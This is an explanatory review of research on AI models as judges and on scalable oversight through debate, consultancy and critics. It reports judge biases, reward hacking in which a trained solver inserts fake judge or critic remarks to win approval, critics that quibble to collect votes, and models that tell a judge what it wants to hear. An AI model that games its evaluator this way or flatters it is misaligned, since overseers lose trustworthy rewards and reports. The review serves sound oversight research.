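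*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tests four newer models as judges: GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Jev, which returns probabilities instead of text. The table shows agreement on a scale where 0 is chance, 1 is perfect and large disagreements count more than small ones. The last column shows how well each human rater agreed with the average of the others.

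| Texts graded | AI judges with each other | AI judges with human raters | Human raters with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language learners' essays | 0.38 | 0.18 | 0.50 |
| Single turns in a conversation | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Whole conversations | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| Long answers to questions | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| Replies in chats about a topic | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Replies in chats between invented characters | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.52 |

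Except on the essays, the AI judges agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other. Most of these texts are not arguments, so the results might differ for debate speeches. On every kind of text, the AI judges agreed with each other more than with people, so adding more of them may not improve the grading much.

### Four biases and how to test for them

Position bias is a tendency to prefer whichever argument comes first, or whichever comes second. Researchers can test for it by showing a judge the same pair in both orders and counting how often its preference changes. A judge that picks one position too often may also be biased. Ocampo and colleagues found that two of their models, Olmo2-7B and Mistral-22B, favoured argument B whatever the instructions or the dimension being judged. Mistral-22B agreed with the human raters 42–43% of the time, hardly more than the roughly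 40% it would have achieved by always answering "B", and its rankings correlated slightly negatively with theirs. Asking the same question again doesn't reveal this bias, because a biased judge can be very consistent. Across three runs, the models changed fewer than 7.75% of their answers.

A researcher can test an AI judge for length bias by padding an argument with words that add nothing and checking whether its grade rises. Human grades are a poor standard for this bias because they also track length. Wachsmuth and Werner found that length alone predicted experts' grades for overall quality better than any other type of feature. Its predictions were off by an average of 0.36 points on the three-point scale, compared with 0.45 for always guessing the mean. Longer arguments may deserve somewhat higher grades, since answering an objection takes words. But a developer who selects an AI judge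 for its agreement with such grades may get one that mostly rewards length, and AI advocates can write at any length.

A model's preference for its own output is harder to isolate, because that output may really be better. The usual test is to have several models grade each other's texts and check whether each gives its own work higher grades than the others give it. Sternlicht and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write 152 speeches and gave them to the best judge from each of five model families. All five rated the speeches above those of human experts. Self-preference can't explain this result for Claude 3.7 or Llama-3.3-70B, which come from other developers. The speeches may have been better, which would fit the later finding that AI models out-persuade championship debaters. Or AI judges may all prefer the way recent models write. No people rated these speeches, so the experiment can't show which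 explanation is right.

Default acceptance is a tendency to approve an answer unless something is obviously wrong with it. Researchers measure it by giving a judge answers known to be right or wrong and counting each kind of mistake. *SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested 16 small models this way on questions from mathematics, science and general reasoning. Each judge saw the question, the correct answer and another model's solution, and only had to decide whether the solution was right. The best judge, Phi-4, was right 89.55% of the time. Among the three best judges, 60–65% of the errors came from accepting wrong answers.

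That share understates the problem when most answers are right. Suppose 80 of 100 answers are right and a judge makes ten mistakes, accepting six wrong answers and rejecting four right ones. It has then accepted 30% of the wrong answers but rejected only 5% of the right ones. These judges were also given the correct answer, which an overseer of a more capable system would not have.

Instructions can make a weak judge even more lenient. When Laddha and colleagues told LLaMA-3.1-8B to be lenient, its accuracy fell from 86.8% to 76.6% because it began to accept wrong answers with plausible reasoning. The same instruction hardly affected Qwen3-14B. Telling a judge to be strict doesn't reliably help, since it made Phi-4-mini reject so many correct answers that its accuracy fell from 87.6% to 75.7%.

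Reasoning at length can also make a judge less accurate. On one set of mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-3B was right 96.0% of the time when it had to answer at once and 85.5% when it could reason at length. When it reasoned, it tended to follow the solution's steps and accept a plausible but wrong step, instead of just comparing the final answers. Demanding a quick verdict doesn't avoid this risk if the overseer wants the argument graded as well as the answer, because the judge then has to read the steps. On questions that required common sense, however, reasoning often helped. Qwen3-4B improved from 71.4% to 94.6% on one test of what pronouns refer to.

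A model in training can learn to exploit any of these biases if its reward depends on the judge.

### Why a panel helps so little

Taking the majority verdict of several judges improved accuracy very little when Laddha and colleagues tried it. They tested all ten panels of three that they could form from their five best judges, and the best panel was right 89.61% of the time, 0.06 percentage points more than Phi-4 alone. If three judges each made mistakes 10.45% of the time, as Phi-4 did, and their mistakes were independent, the majority would be wrong only about 3% of the time.

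The judges were mostly wrong about the same answers. If each of $K$ judges errs at a rate $\epsilon$, and the errors of any two have a correlation of $\rho$, the variance of the share of judges who err is

$$\frac{\epsilon(1-\epsilon)}{K}\,[1+(K-1)\rho].$$

If judges' errors are uncorrelated, averaging the scores of three judges reduces the variance to a third of a single judge's. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, averaging three scores reduces it only to 87%, and adding more judges cannot bring it below 80%.

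Laddha and colleagues had three copies of Qwen3-4B criticise each other's verdicts and revise their own. This lowered accuracy to 87.0%, from 87.8% for the model alone. In 35–40% of the cases where the copies disagreed at first, a copy with the right verdict switched to a wrong one because of bad reasoning from the others.

Rao and Callison-Burch found that judges of very different designs often make the same mistakes. They examined the verdicts that Jev was most confident about but that disagreed with the human raters. On these, the other three judges repeated Jev's answer 96% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if their errors were independent. With a second model of Jev's type, the figures were 86.5% and 48%. The developers' more expensive models repeated the same errors. Using Jev's verdict when it was confident and another judge's when it wasn't improved accuracy by at most 2.7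 points over the best single judge, even when the confidence threshold was chosen with hindsight.

Some of these shared errors may instead reflect conventions that the human raters followed but nobody had written into the instructions, as the AI judges gave lower marks than the humans on most of the graded scales. This wouldn't explain the small judges' shared errors, because Laddha and colleagues used questions with known answers. Rao and Callison-Burch also cite an earlier study of more than 350 models, in which the larger and more accurate ones made highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. Better models may therefore not be more independent judges.

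Agreement among AI judges is also a poor way to estimate their accuracy. *DS@GT ARC at Touché* (2026), by a team in a competition for AI debating systems, tested this method. The leading models often agreed strongly, partly because some belonged to the same family, but estimates based on their consensus did not reliably match the official scores. The mismatch was largest for the philosopher Paul Grice's maxim of quality, which is that speakers should say only what they have good grounds to believe. This is probably the criterion in the competition that is closest to truth.

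### When AI and human judges disagree

These studies mostly treat human grades as the standard. An older experiment with GPT-4o, a 2024 model, shows how doubtful that standard can be. Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn had asked 31 US federal judges to decide an appeal against a conviction for aiding war crimes. They varied whether the defendant was sympathetic and whether an earlier decision, or precedent, favoured upholding or reversing the conviction. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-4o the same case 100 times, 25 times for each combination of defendant and precedent.

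The largest difference came when the defendant was sympathetic but the precedent favoured upholding the conviction. GPT-4o upheld the conviction every time, law students 91% of the time, and the judges only 40% of the time. Overall, the precedent had a significant effect on GPT-4o's decisions and the defendant's character did not, while the reverse was true for the judges.

GPT-4o still often failed to follow precedent. It upheld the conviction in 49 of 50 runs when the precedent favoured this, but also in about three quarters of the runs when the precedent favoured reversal. Posner and Saran suspect a bias towards affirming the lower court, which looks rather like default acceptance. GPT-4o also had to work from summaries of the longest documents, and the human sample was small.

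None of the judges mentioned sympathy in their written reasons, so anyone grading those reasons for cogency would have been grading an explanation that left out part of what influenced the decision.

In a newer replication, *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) tested GPT-5 on a dispute over which state's law should apply to a car accident. GPT-5 gave the legally expected answer in all 200 runs, while 61 federal judges had done so 52% of the time. The judges may have departed from the law deliberately. One state's law capped the badly injured passenger's compensation for pain and suffering at $250,000, although the court had assessed it at $750,000. The judges applied that cap in 31% of cases, although the law called for it in 46%.

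Whether the models judged better depends on what judges should do. Legal formalists think judges should apply the law as written, and by that standard the models did better. Legal realists reply that judges also consider justice and consequences, and that the law develops partly because judges sometimes depart from it. Posner and Saran add that one of the two states whose courts might hear the accident case has a flexible standard, which may have left the judges free to choose. They don't try to settle the dispute, and measuring further how often models and judges agree couldn't settle it.

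### Do better arguments have truer conclusions?

A high grade is useful to an overseer only if arguments with true conclusions tend to receive it. Grading for effectiveness doesn't ensure this, since people found the case for a conspiracy theory about as persuasive as the case against it. Grading for cogency is more promising, but it depends on what the grader knows. The argument about the rat study that relied on a copying error would deserve a high grade even from a statistician, if he had no way to discover the error. The official might also give a high grade to the argument about the technician's knowledge, which a statistician would reject as irrelevant. Her grades for cogency could therefore measure little more than whether an argument convinced her.

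There seems to be no direct test yet of whether AI judges give higher grades to arguments with true conclusions. The nearest evidence, which doesn't settle the question, comes from Laddha and colleagues, who compared how well AI judges recognise correct answers with how well they grade summaries and conversations. Judges that were better at recognising correct answers also tended to agree more with human grades for summaries (a correlation of 0.84). The correlation was weaker (0.61) for conversations, where the standard was the grades of two much larger models. Phi-4 was the best of the 16 judges at recognising correct answers but only ninth at grading conversations, where the best was Phi-4-Reasoning, a version trained to reason at length. Skill at one task is therefore an unreliable guide to skill at the other.

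A direct test would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could have a judge grade the cogency of each side's argument in debates about questions with known answers, without showing it the answers or asking it who is right. They would then count how often the side with the true answer got the higher grade. The debates about science-fiction stories would be adequate for a first test, though debates that are difficult because of the reasoning involved would be more informative.

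## Critics that may agree, compared with assigned advocates

Most comparisons between debate and consultancy put consultancy at a disadvantage. The experimenters make the consultant defend the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always believes the consultant will be right only half the time, however much the consultant knows. If the consultant could instead defend the answer it believed, and it was right about 90% of the questions, the same judge would be right 90% of the time. A method that beats assigned consultancy may therefore still be worse than asking the model what it thinks.

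Kenton and colleagues say that assigning an advocate its answer is meant to imitate the worst case of RLHF, in which the people giving feedback can't tell right answers from wrong ones. But a model in ordinary use chooses its own answers, and most of them may be right.

### Letting the consultant choose

Roger (2024), in *Open consultancy*, proposed letting the model choose its side. In training, the model picks an answer and defends it, and it gets a higher reward the more convincing the judge finds the defence. After training, the developer asks which answer the model would defend and accepts that one. The proposal is meant for models that might try to mislead their overseers. If the truth is easier to argue for, even such a model has to defend it to get the highest reward.

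Suppose the best argument for the right answer convinces the judge 80% of the time, and the best argument for the wrong answer 60% of the time. In assigned consultancy, the judge accepts 80% of the right answers and rejects 40% of the wrong ones, so she is right 60% of the time. An open consultant that has learned what convinces her always defends the right answer, so the method is right every time.

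If the two figures are reversed, assigned consultancy is right 40% of the time and open consultancy never is. The rat study could easily be such a case, since the official may find it more convincing that the technician weighed each pup separately than that the researchers dosed the mothers. Roger points out that an overseer who knew that the truth had no advantage should decide at random instead of consulting an AI, but the official has no way of knowing whether it has one.

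Assigning sides can also discourage honest work. If a question requires a long calculation, an assigned advocate that does the calculation openly will refute its own side half the time. An open consultant can calculate first and then defend the result.

Akbir Khan, who led the 2024 experiments with more persuasive debaters, objected that nothing in consultancy makes the truth more convincing. Someone can write plausible arguments both that the square root of 3 is rational and that it is irrational. A non-expert who reads only one of them may accept it, whichever it is, but in a debate she reads both and can accept only one.

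### When the judge can see all the evidence

Kenton and colleagues compared these arrangements on questions where the judge had the same information as the debaters, which were copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro. Judges were more accurate after debates than after assigned consultancies on the text questions, which covered mathematics, logic, science, general knowledge and common misconceptions.

Debate did not reliably make judges more accurate than they were alone. On the text questions, GPT-3.5 was more accurate with a debate (p = 0.037), but the difference for Gemini 1.0 Pro was not statistically significant (p = 0.1). Gemma-7B, the weakest judge, and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was judging copies of itself, both did better alone. On college-level questions with images, where Gemini 1.5 Pro was the only judge, its accuracy with a debate did not differ significantly from its accuracy when answering directly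 (p = 0.11).

The researchers also read 24 debates that Gemini 1.5 Pro had judged wrongly despite having all the evidence. In 11 of the 12 about formal logic, the judge had made a logical error of its own, even though the losing debater had often identified the flaw correctly. Six of the 12 about common misconceptions involved an ambiguous question that the dishonest debater interpreted in its own favour.

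To study open consultancy, Kenton and colleagues reused their existing sessions in which the consultant's assigned answer matched the answer the same model gave when asked directly. They constructed open debates in the same way, with an opponent that always took the other side. This avoids running new sessions, but it doesn't show what a model would do if it could choose which answer to defend.

In the open consultancies, judges tended to agree with the consultant whether it was right or wrong. In the open debates, they did slightly worse than in the consultancies when the model's choice was right, but much better when it was wrong. On questions where the judge could see everything, these effects roughly cancelled out in overall accuracy.

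Even so, the debates would probably have given better training rewards, because the judges' acceptance rates for right and wrong answers were further apart.

### A critic with a choice

The opponent in an open debate has to object even when the answer is right. Researchers had already studied critics without an assigned side. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), William Saunders and colleagues found that model-written criticism helped people find flaws in summaries. Larger models were better critics, but their own work was also harder to criticise. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), Nat McAleese and colleagues found that such criticism also helped people find bugs in model-written programs. Critics also invented faults, so a reader still had to check the criticism.

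In May 2026, Elasky and colleagues tested whether a critic that may agree helps a weaker AI judge. A proposer answers a question, and a second copy of the same model reads the answer, decides whether to agree, and gives its reasons. Both then make two rounds of speeches, and the judge decides whether the answer is right. They compared this with open consultancy, where the proposer defends its answer and there is no critic.

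The tasks were 976 competitive programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. In each puzzle, a few examples show one coloured grid turning into another, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The researchers could check every answer automatically, and the judge could see the whole problem.

| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Solved alone by debater / judge | Consultancy (macro-F1) | Debate (macro-F1) | Gain in points |
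|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 61% / 29% | 0.615 | 0.773 | 15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 63% / 13% | 0.766 | 0.906 | 14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programs | 74% / 65% | 0.692 | 0.833 | 14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programs | 68% / 59% | 0.777 | 0.791 | 1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programs | 65% / 52% | 0.741 | 0.739 | −0.2 |

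The first three gains are statistically significant, and the last two differences are not. With simpler instructions for the judge, the gain for Qwen3.5-122B fell to 7.3 points, mainly because the consultancy score rose. Elasky and colleagues consider 7.3 points the more reliable estimate. Using it, the three gains range from about 7 to 16 points.

### What macro-F1 measures

The published error rates for the two Claude models show why the researchers didn't rely on accuracy. The proposer gave 72 right answers and 47 wrong ones.

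| What the judge read | Right answers accepted (of 72) | Wrong answers accepted (of 47) | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The answer alone | 47 | 19 | 63% | 0.62 |
| The answer and the proposer's defence | 69 | 33 | 70% | 0.62 |
| A debate with the critic | 71 | 22 | 81% | 0.77 |

Macro-F1 averages a score for right answers and a score for wrong ones, and each score is

$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{correct verdicts on that kind of answer}}{2\times\text{correct verdicts on that kind of answer}+\text{all mistakes}}.$$

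In the debates, the judge correctly accepted 71 right answers, correctly rejected 25 wrong ones, and made 23 mistakes. The F1 score is 142/165, or 0.86, for right answers and 50/73, or 0.68, for wrong ones, and the average is 0.77.

The proposer's defence raised accuracy by seven points because it helped the judge recognise right answers. But it also led the judge to accept 14 more wrong ones, so macro-F1 hardly changed. The critic removed most of that harm and kept the benefit. The judge's acceptance rate was 25 points higher for right answers than for wrong ones with the answer alone, 26 points higher with the defence and 52 points higher with the critic. If these verdicts were used as rewards, the critic would roughly double the average difference in reward between right and wrong answers that the model learns from.

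A researcher who had worked on earlier debate experiments objected that macro-F1 favours judges who divide their verdicts more evenly, even if they are guessing. In reply, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) calculated in an updated account, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, that guessing at the rates observed in the largest programming comparison would have given debate a lead of only about one point. They also reported plain accuracy, which rose by 7.6 to 10.9 points in the three successful pairings and by an insignificant 0.6 and 1.3 points in the others. The benefit is real, though somewhat smaller than macro-F1 suggests.

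### Why the critic helped some judges and not others

Elasky and colleagues propose that a critic helps only if it is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and only if the judge checks what the critic writes instead of just summarising it.

The pairings succeeded where the critic had a clear advantage over the judge. In the three successful pairings, the critic's macro-F1 was roughly 12 to 20 points higher than that of a judge reading only the answer. In the other two, it was about equal or lower. The critic's own ability to solve the problems did not predict which pairings succeeded. Neither did its being better at checking answers than at producing them, since this was true in every pairing.

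The same condition explains why debate's lead over consultancy shrank when the researchers changed the judge. The lead fell from 14 points to 3.3 when a judge as large as the critic replaced Qwen3.5-35B. With simpler instructions as well, it fell to 1.9 points, a difference that could be due to chance. Debate scored between 0.83 and 0.85 throughout, while consultancy rose from 0.69 to as much as 0.82. The critic seems to have raised the weak judge to about its own level, and the stronger judge was already close to that level.

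A programming problem shows how a judge can check a critic's claim. The program had to decide whether a tree with $n$ nodes could have subtree sizes that add up to $s$, and build one if so. The proposer's program rejected $s$ as too small only if it was less than $n$. Without a critic, the judge traced the examples supplied with the problem, found no error and accepted the program. When the critic pointed out that the smallest possible total is $2n-1$, the judge tried three nodes and a total of 3, worked out that the minimum was 5, and rejected the program.

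In another case, the critic correctly warned the judge, gpt-oss-20B, that a program failed when its input was zero. The judge wrote a table of tests in which the program handled zero as a special case. The program had no such case, but the judge accepted the program with 99% confidence.

To measure how often judges did their own checking, the researchers had Claude Opus review transcripts in which the judge had reached the right verdict. The three judges that benefited checked for themselves in at least 88% of these cases, in both consultancies and debates. For gpt-oss-20B, the share fell from 82% in consultancies to 31% in debates, and for Qwen3-4B from 67% to 53%. No person verified Claude's labels, but the fall for gpt-oss-20B is too large to dismiss easily.

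It is less clear that the judge needs to check the critic. A judge who copied a better critic would improve without checking anything, and Elasky and colleagues concede in the updated account that the judge is probably "just rubber stamping" the critic. For Qwen3.5-35B, recall (the share of the relevant cases that the judge identifies) was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when it was wrong. Part of that fall may be because critics make more mistakes on harder questions. Both conditions held in the same three pairings and failed in the other two, so the results can't show whether the judge has to meet the second condition.

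The update also tested three pairs of models on mathematics, where gpt-oss-20B did score higher with debate (0.746) than with consultancy (0.682). But it scored 0.750 when it read only the answer, so the critic had only undone the harm from the proposer's defence. Qwen3-4B also did better with the answer alone (0.625) than with debate (0.575) or consultancy (0.541). A higher score than open consultancy is therefore not enough to show that a critic is useful, and researchers should also compare debate with a judge that sees only the answer.

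Additional advocacy did not help as the critic's independent assessment did. A second consultant with its own answer brought no significant gain for Qwen3.5-35B and lowered Qwen3-4B's score by nearly six points. The rebuttals also added nothing measurable. In the three successful pairings, judges who read only the answer and the critic's opening reached the same verdict as judges of full debates 94–99% of the time. For the Claude models, leaving out the later speeches cut the estimated cost from $1.55 to $0.76 per puzzle.

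### An earlier failure

Elasky and Nakasako reported mostly negative results in February 2026. Debaters in their experiment could also choose their positions, but debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions. When both participants were wrong, judges tended to accept whatever sounded plausible, and reading the debate made them more likely to do so.

Some of the failures came from errors in the answer key. The later study reviewed BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 programming tasks used in the earlier one, and found problems in 57% of the tasks. One task asked for a series of dates that included both the first and the last day. The range from 1 to 10 January contains ten dates, but the test accepted only nine. Both debaters wrote programs that returned ten, and the judge approved them, but the experiment counted this as a mistake.

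For the main experiment, the researchers therefore chose tasks with more reliable answers. They also dropped a plan to include mathematics in the original study, because models sometimes reached the right number through bad reasoning. In one case, the critic accepted an unproved step that the whole solution depended on, but the final answer matched the answer key.

### Arguing for what one already favours

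Assigning sides might help the judge if models argue less well against their own opinions, because the debater defending what it thinks is false would tend to lose. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, looked for this effect on moral dilemmas and other questions of opinion. They asked four models each question five times and then reworded it, and kept the 145 of 300 questions on which every model's answer stayed the same. The models then debated each other, with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge.

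All four models won more often when they defended the side they already favoured, and they were also more persuasive for that side as consultants. Yet when GPT-5 compared individual arguments by the same model, it rated those against the model's own opinion as clearer and more relevant. Those arguments also tended to contain more evidence. An overseer who graded the arguments separately could therefore prefer the ones the models didn't believe.

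The judge's opinions may explain some of the persuasive advantage. In debates where both sides wrote simultaneously, the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, gave 24 verdicts on each question and chose the same side 84.5% of the time on average, regardless of which models were arguing. If it shared most of the debaters' opinions, they would win more often with their favoured side even if they argued both sides equally well. The questions have no agreed answers, so the experiment can't show whether belief makes a model a better advocate for the truth.

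Before some sessions, Carro and colleagues told the models that the judge was likely to disagree with them. The models then frequently defended the judge's supposed view instead of their own, which they rarely did otherwise. This matters more for open consultancy than the previous result does, because a consultant's free choice is evidence of what it believes only if it has no reason to choose what the judge wants to hear.

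### When nobody has to object

An overseer can learn from a critic's agreement if the critic is free to disagree, and a critic that may agree doesn't have to invent faults in good work, as an assigned opponent does. If 90 of 100 answers are right, an assigned opponent will attack all 90, and a weak judge may believe some of the attacks. In the experiments by Elasky and colleagues, critics that could agree objected to only 1–16% of the right answers. A critic that may agree should therefore work better than an assigned opponent when most answers are right, the critic judges them much better than the overseer can, and the critic has no reason to hide what it finds.

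The disadvantage is that some wrong answers get no opposition. The critics approved between 22% and 53% of the wrong answers, depending on the pairing. Since each critic was a copy of the proposer, it probably had many of the same blind spots. On the puzzles, the critic usually approved a wrong answer because it accepted the proposer's mistaken rule and checked the grid against that rule, so the judge read two arguments for the same error.

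This could happen with the rat study. Most of the papers that Lazic and his co-authors sampled did not show a correct count, so a critic trained on such papers might find nothing wrong with counting 160 pups. The official would see two AI systems agree and feel more confident. An opponent assigned to attack the analysis would at least have to look for a weakness, and might find the sentence on page 43.

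Letting the critic agree is also risky if the model acts to get bad work accepted, because a critic that is a copy of the model can approve that work. The gains on programs and puzzles may not extend to such cases. In a research note from November 2026, debate was little or no better than a lone judge at spotting sabotaged research.

An overseer could combine the two methods by having a critic assess every answer and then assigning an opponent to attack the ones it approved. The Claude critic approved 94 answers, 24 of them wrong, so the opponent would have to argue against 70 right answers to give the judge another chance to catch the 24 wrong ones. This would help only if the judge could tell real objections from invented ones, which Elasky and colleagues did not test.

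## Training a model by debate before a weaker judge

The critics that Elasky and colleagues tested had not been trained against their judge, and neither had most debaters in the earlier experiments. Those results therefore show how a judge performs against a model that doesn't know the judge's weaknesses. Training against the judge teaches the model to exploit those weaknesses, because each update makes whatever earned a reward more common, including whatever the judge rewarded by mistake.

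Suppose a judge wrongly approves any answer that contains one confident phrase, and the phrase appears in 1% of answers. In a one-off test, this weakness lowers accuracy by at most one percentage point. In training, answers with the phrase get more reward than they should. If each update multiplies the odds of the phrase by 1.1, it will appear in 99% of answers after 100 updates.

A reward that keeps rising while accuracy falls is the sign of judge hacking. Early in training both often rise, because solving the task better is one way to satisfy the judge. Accuracy starts to fall once exploiting the judge's errors becomes easier than solving the task better. Developers can always track the reward, but they need an answer key to measure accuracy, so most of these experiments use mathematics.

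### Self-play on reading questions

Arnesen and colleagues were the first to show that training models to win debates can make a judge more accurate. A small Llama model debated copies of itself about stories that the judge couldn't see. At each of its two turns, the model wrote two speeches, and the debate continued separately from each, so every debate had four endings. A speech's reward was the judge's average confidence in its side across the endings that followed from it. Training then made the model more likely to write the speech with the higher reward in each pair.

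The debater's win rate against other versions of itself rose from 31% to 67%. The researchers also trained consultants, and the judge went from agreeing with them 36% of the time to 50%. After training, debaters quoted almost twice as many words from the story, while consultants seemed to quote less. By the end, 98% of what consultants quoted in their second speech had already appeared in their first.

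The researchers then replaced the judge with GPT-4o, which had played no part in the training. Its rankings of the different versions of the debater had a correlation of 0.98 with the original judge's. For the consultants the correlation was only 0.51, apparently because they had learned to persuade the original judge in particular.

The experimenters assigned the sides, so this study could show whether the judge improved but not whether the model learned to give better answers. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) did train a model to solve problems, and to write solutions that a smaller model could check. They rewarded the larger model in one role for correct solutions that convinced the smaller model, and in another role for wrong solutions that convinced it. They trained the smaller model on both kinds of solution.

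People checking solutions under time pressure became better at judging those the model wrote in its helpful role and worse at judging those it wrote in its deceptive role. Making solutions easier to check also meant that the model solved fewer problems than one trained only to be correct. Training requires the right answers, which people overseeing a more capable system may not have.

### A solver, a critic and a frozen judge

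In a 2026 experiment, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind used correct answers only to measure the results. They trained one model, of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, in two roles on problems resembling those in a leading American school mathematics competition. As solver it wrote a solution, and as critic it argued that a solution was wrong. The judge was a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which they did not train during the experiment. Working alone, the judge solved about 67% of the problems reserved for testing. The solver started slightly below that and soon overtook it.

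For each solution, the judge voted eight times on whether the final answer was right. The solver's reward was the share $r$ of votes in its favour, and the critic's was $1-r$. If six votes went to the solver, it earned 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The researchers compared four arrangements:

- AI feedback alone: the judge reads the solution and votes.
- Debate: the judge reads the solution and the critic's objection.
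- Debate with a rebuttal: the solver also answers the objection before the vote.
- Verified answers: a program compares the final answer with the answer key, which gives a rough ceiling for the other three.

After training, users would get only the solver's first answer. In a post about the experiment, Kenton and colleagues explain that they use the critic to make the reward more accurate, so they mostly don't mind what it writes as long as the solver improves.

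### Two points higher, and stable

| Source of the solver's reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge and critic | 74.7% |
| Verified answers | 77.3% |

Verified answers beat the judge alone by 4.67 percentage points (using unrounded figures), and debate beat it by 2.11. Debate therefore recovered

$$\frac{74.74-72.63}{77.30-72.63}=\frac{2.11}{4.67}\approx 45\%$$

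of the gap. This percentage is less certain than it looks. The researchers ran the training with verified answers only once, and the 95% interval for its peak extends down to 75.85%. If that were the true ceiling, debate would have recovered 66% of the gap.

The results after the peak matter more. With the judge alone, the solver's accuracy fell while its reward kept rising, whereas with debate, accuracy levelled off and stayed near its peak. The table doesn't show this difference because it reports each run at its best point, which the researchers found using the answer key. A company training a model to write statistical reports like the one on the rats would have no answer key, so it would see only the rising reward and have no reason to stop. A method that keeps accuracy steady through further training would help this company more than one whose peak is two points higher but can't be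 located.

The researchers tracked the judge during training with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which measures how closely verdicts match the truth. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. A judge who accepts 55 of 60 right answers and 25 of 40 wrong ones scores 0.36. The coefficient fell steadily in the runs without a critic and held up much longer in debate.

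Some of the delay may come from slower learning, since a solver that learns more slowly also takes longer to discover the judge's weaknesses. The debate runs used a learning rate a quarter as large as the baseline's, and only half of each batch trained the solver. But when the researchers matched solvers and critics against slightly earlier and later versions of each other, both seemed to have largely stopped improving by about 40% of the way through training, so the stable accuracy after that is hard to explain by slow learning alone.

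Without a critic, the solver began inserting remarks in which it posed as the judge or critic. About 90% of its answers contained such remarks by 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. The judge's explanations shrank from 3,000 words to 500.

In one problem from late in such a run, a boss adds letters 1 to 9, in order, to the top of a secretary's pile during the day, and the secretary types the top letter whenever there is time. By lunch, the secretary has typed letter 8. The task is to count the possible typing orders after lunch. The solver reasoned that any selection of letters 1 to 7 might remain in the pile, assumed that letter 9 would arrive next and be typed first, and answered $2^7=128$.

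But the secretary may already have typed letter 9, or may receive it after typing some of the others. If $k$ of the first seven letters remain, there are $k+2$ possible orders, and summing over all selections of remaining letters gives 704. The solution also contained a claim that the critic "can't find flaws" and a prediction of an "easy win", and the judge accepted the answer 128.

Such tricks also generalize easily to new problems. With the training set cut to a fifth of its size, the solver trained on verified answers did noticeably worse on unfamiliar problems, while the solver trained by the judge lost much less of its reward. A remark that fools the judge can work on any problem, but a method for counting typing orders helps with only a few.

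### Why the critic needed a word limit

Debate's success depended on limiting what the critic could write. In preliminary runs without a limit, the critic's objections grew much longer and the judge sided with it on almost every problem. The solver's accuracy collapsed, presumably because a judge who rejects nearly everything gives right and wrong answers almost the same reward.

The researchers then limited objections to 50, 100 or 150 words and penalised the critic in proportion to any excess, but let it reason privately at any length. Debate worked about equally well with all three limits, although at 150 words the critic became more aggressive and occasionally dominated. Kenton and colleagues think that without a restriction like this, debate training probably leads to hacking the judge by default.

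A critic can sometimes expose a mistake in a hundred words. In one problem, the solver had to find the smallest possible value of an expression. It worked out a lower bound for a certain sum, assumed that the sum could reach this bound, and got about 15.86. The critic objected that the sum can't reach it, and the judge checked this, agreed, and ruled against the solver. The right answer is about 15.97, so a judge looking only for an implausible result would have had little reason to suspect the solver's answer. But a hundred-word limit could prevent a critic from explaining a subtler mistake, such as a flaw in an elaborate statistical model, which may take a page.

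### An honest critic with a dishonest reward

The researchers tried two sets of instructions for the critic. One told it to act as an "Honest Broker", confirming correct solutions and raising only errors that changed the answer. The other told it to present the strongest case against every solution. After training, both critics attacked almost everything. When they found no real gap in the solution, they quibbled about the wording of the problem, such as whether a number had to be real or could be complex.

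This is because the critic receives no reward if it confirms a correct solution and all eight votes go to the solver, but receives 0.125 if a quibble wins over one vote. An instruction to be honest can make the critic act as an appraiser for a single session, but training will make it an advocate again if only objections are rewarded.

Kenton and colleagues instead used an answer key to reward the critic for leading the judge to the right verdict, but the critic improved only slowly. When they rewarded it for correctly classifying solutions as right or wrong, it learned to do so reasonably well. The critic could tell whether a solution was right but had trouble persuading this judge, perhaps because the judge's votes were too noisy or because the judge rarely changed its verdict. An overseer without an answer key could not use either reward.

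Instructions had little lasting effect on the solver either. When told to write convincing solutions with wrong final answers, it did so at first, and once revealed the instruction by writing, "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". During training it went back to solving the problems because right answers won more votes, and its peak accuracy was close to normal. The researchers consider this a mild test, since a model that had learned to deceive in earlier training might be harder to correct.

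The team also tried simpler remedies without a critic. Having the judge choose the better of two solutions led to faster hacking. Making the solver write in short numbered steps, which should be easier to check, lowered its peak accuracy and eventually led to worse hacking than in the baseline.

### A weaker judge and another round

The researchers also tested a judge that could hardly solve the problems itself, by stopping it from reasoning before its verdict and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words. Without a critic, the solver hacked this weakened judge very quickly. Debate helped, and debate with a rebuttal helped more. Training with the weakened judge and a rebuttal produced a solver nearly as accurate as training with the normal judge and no rebuttal. Preliminary runs with the normal judge had shown no benefit from a rebuttal.

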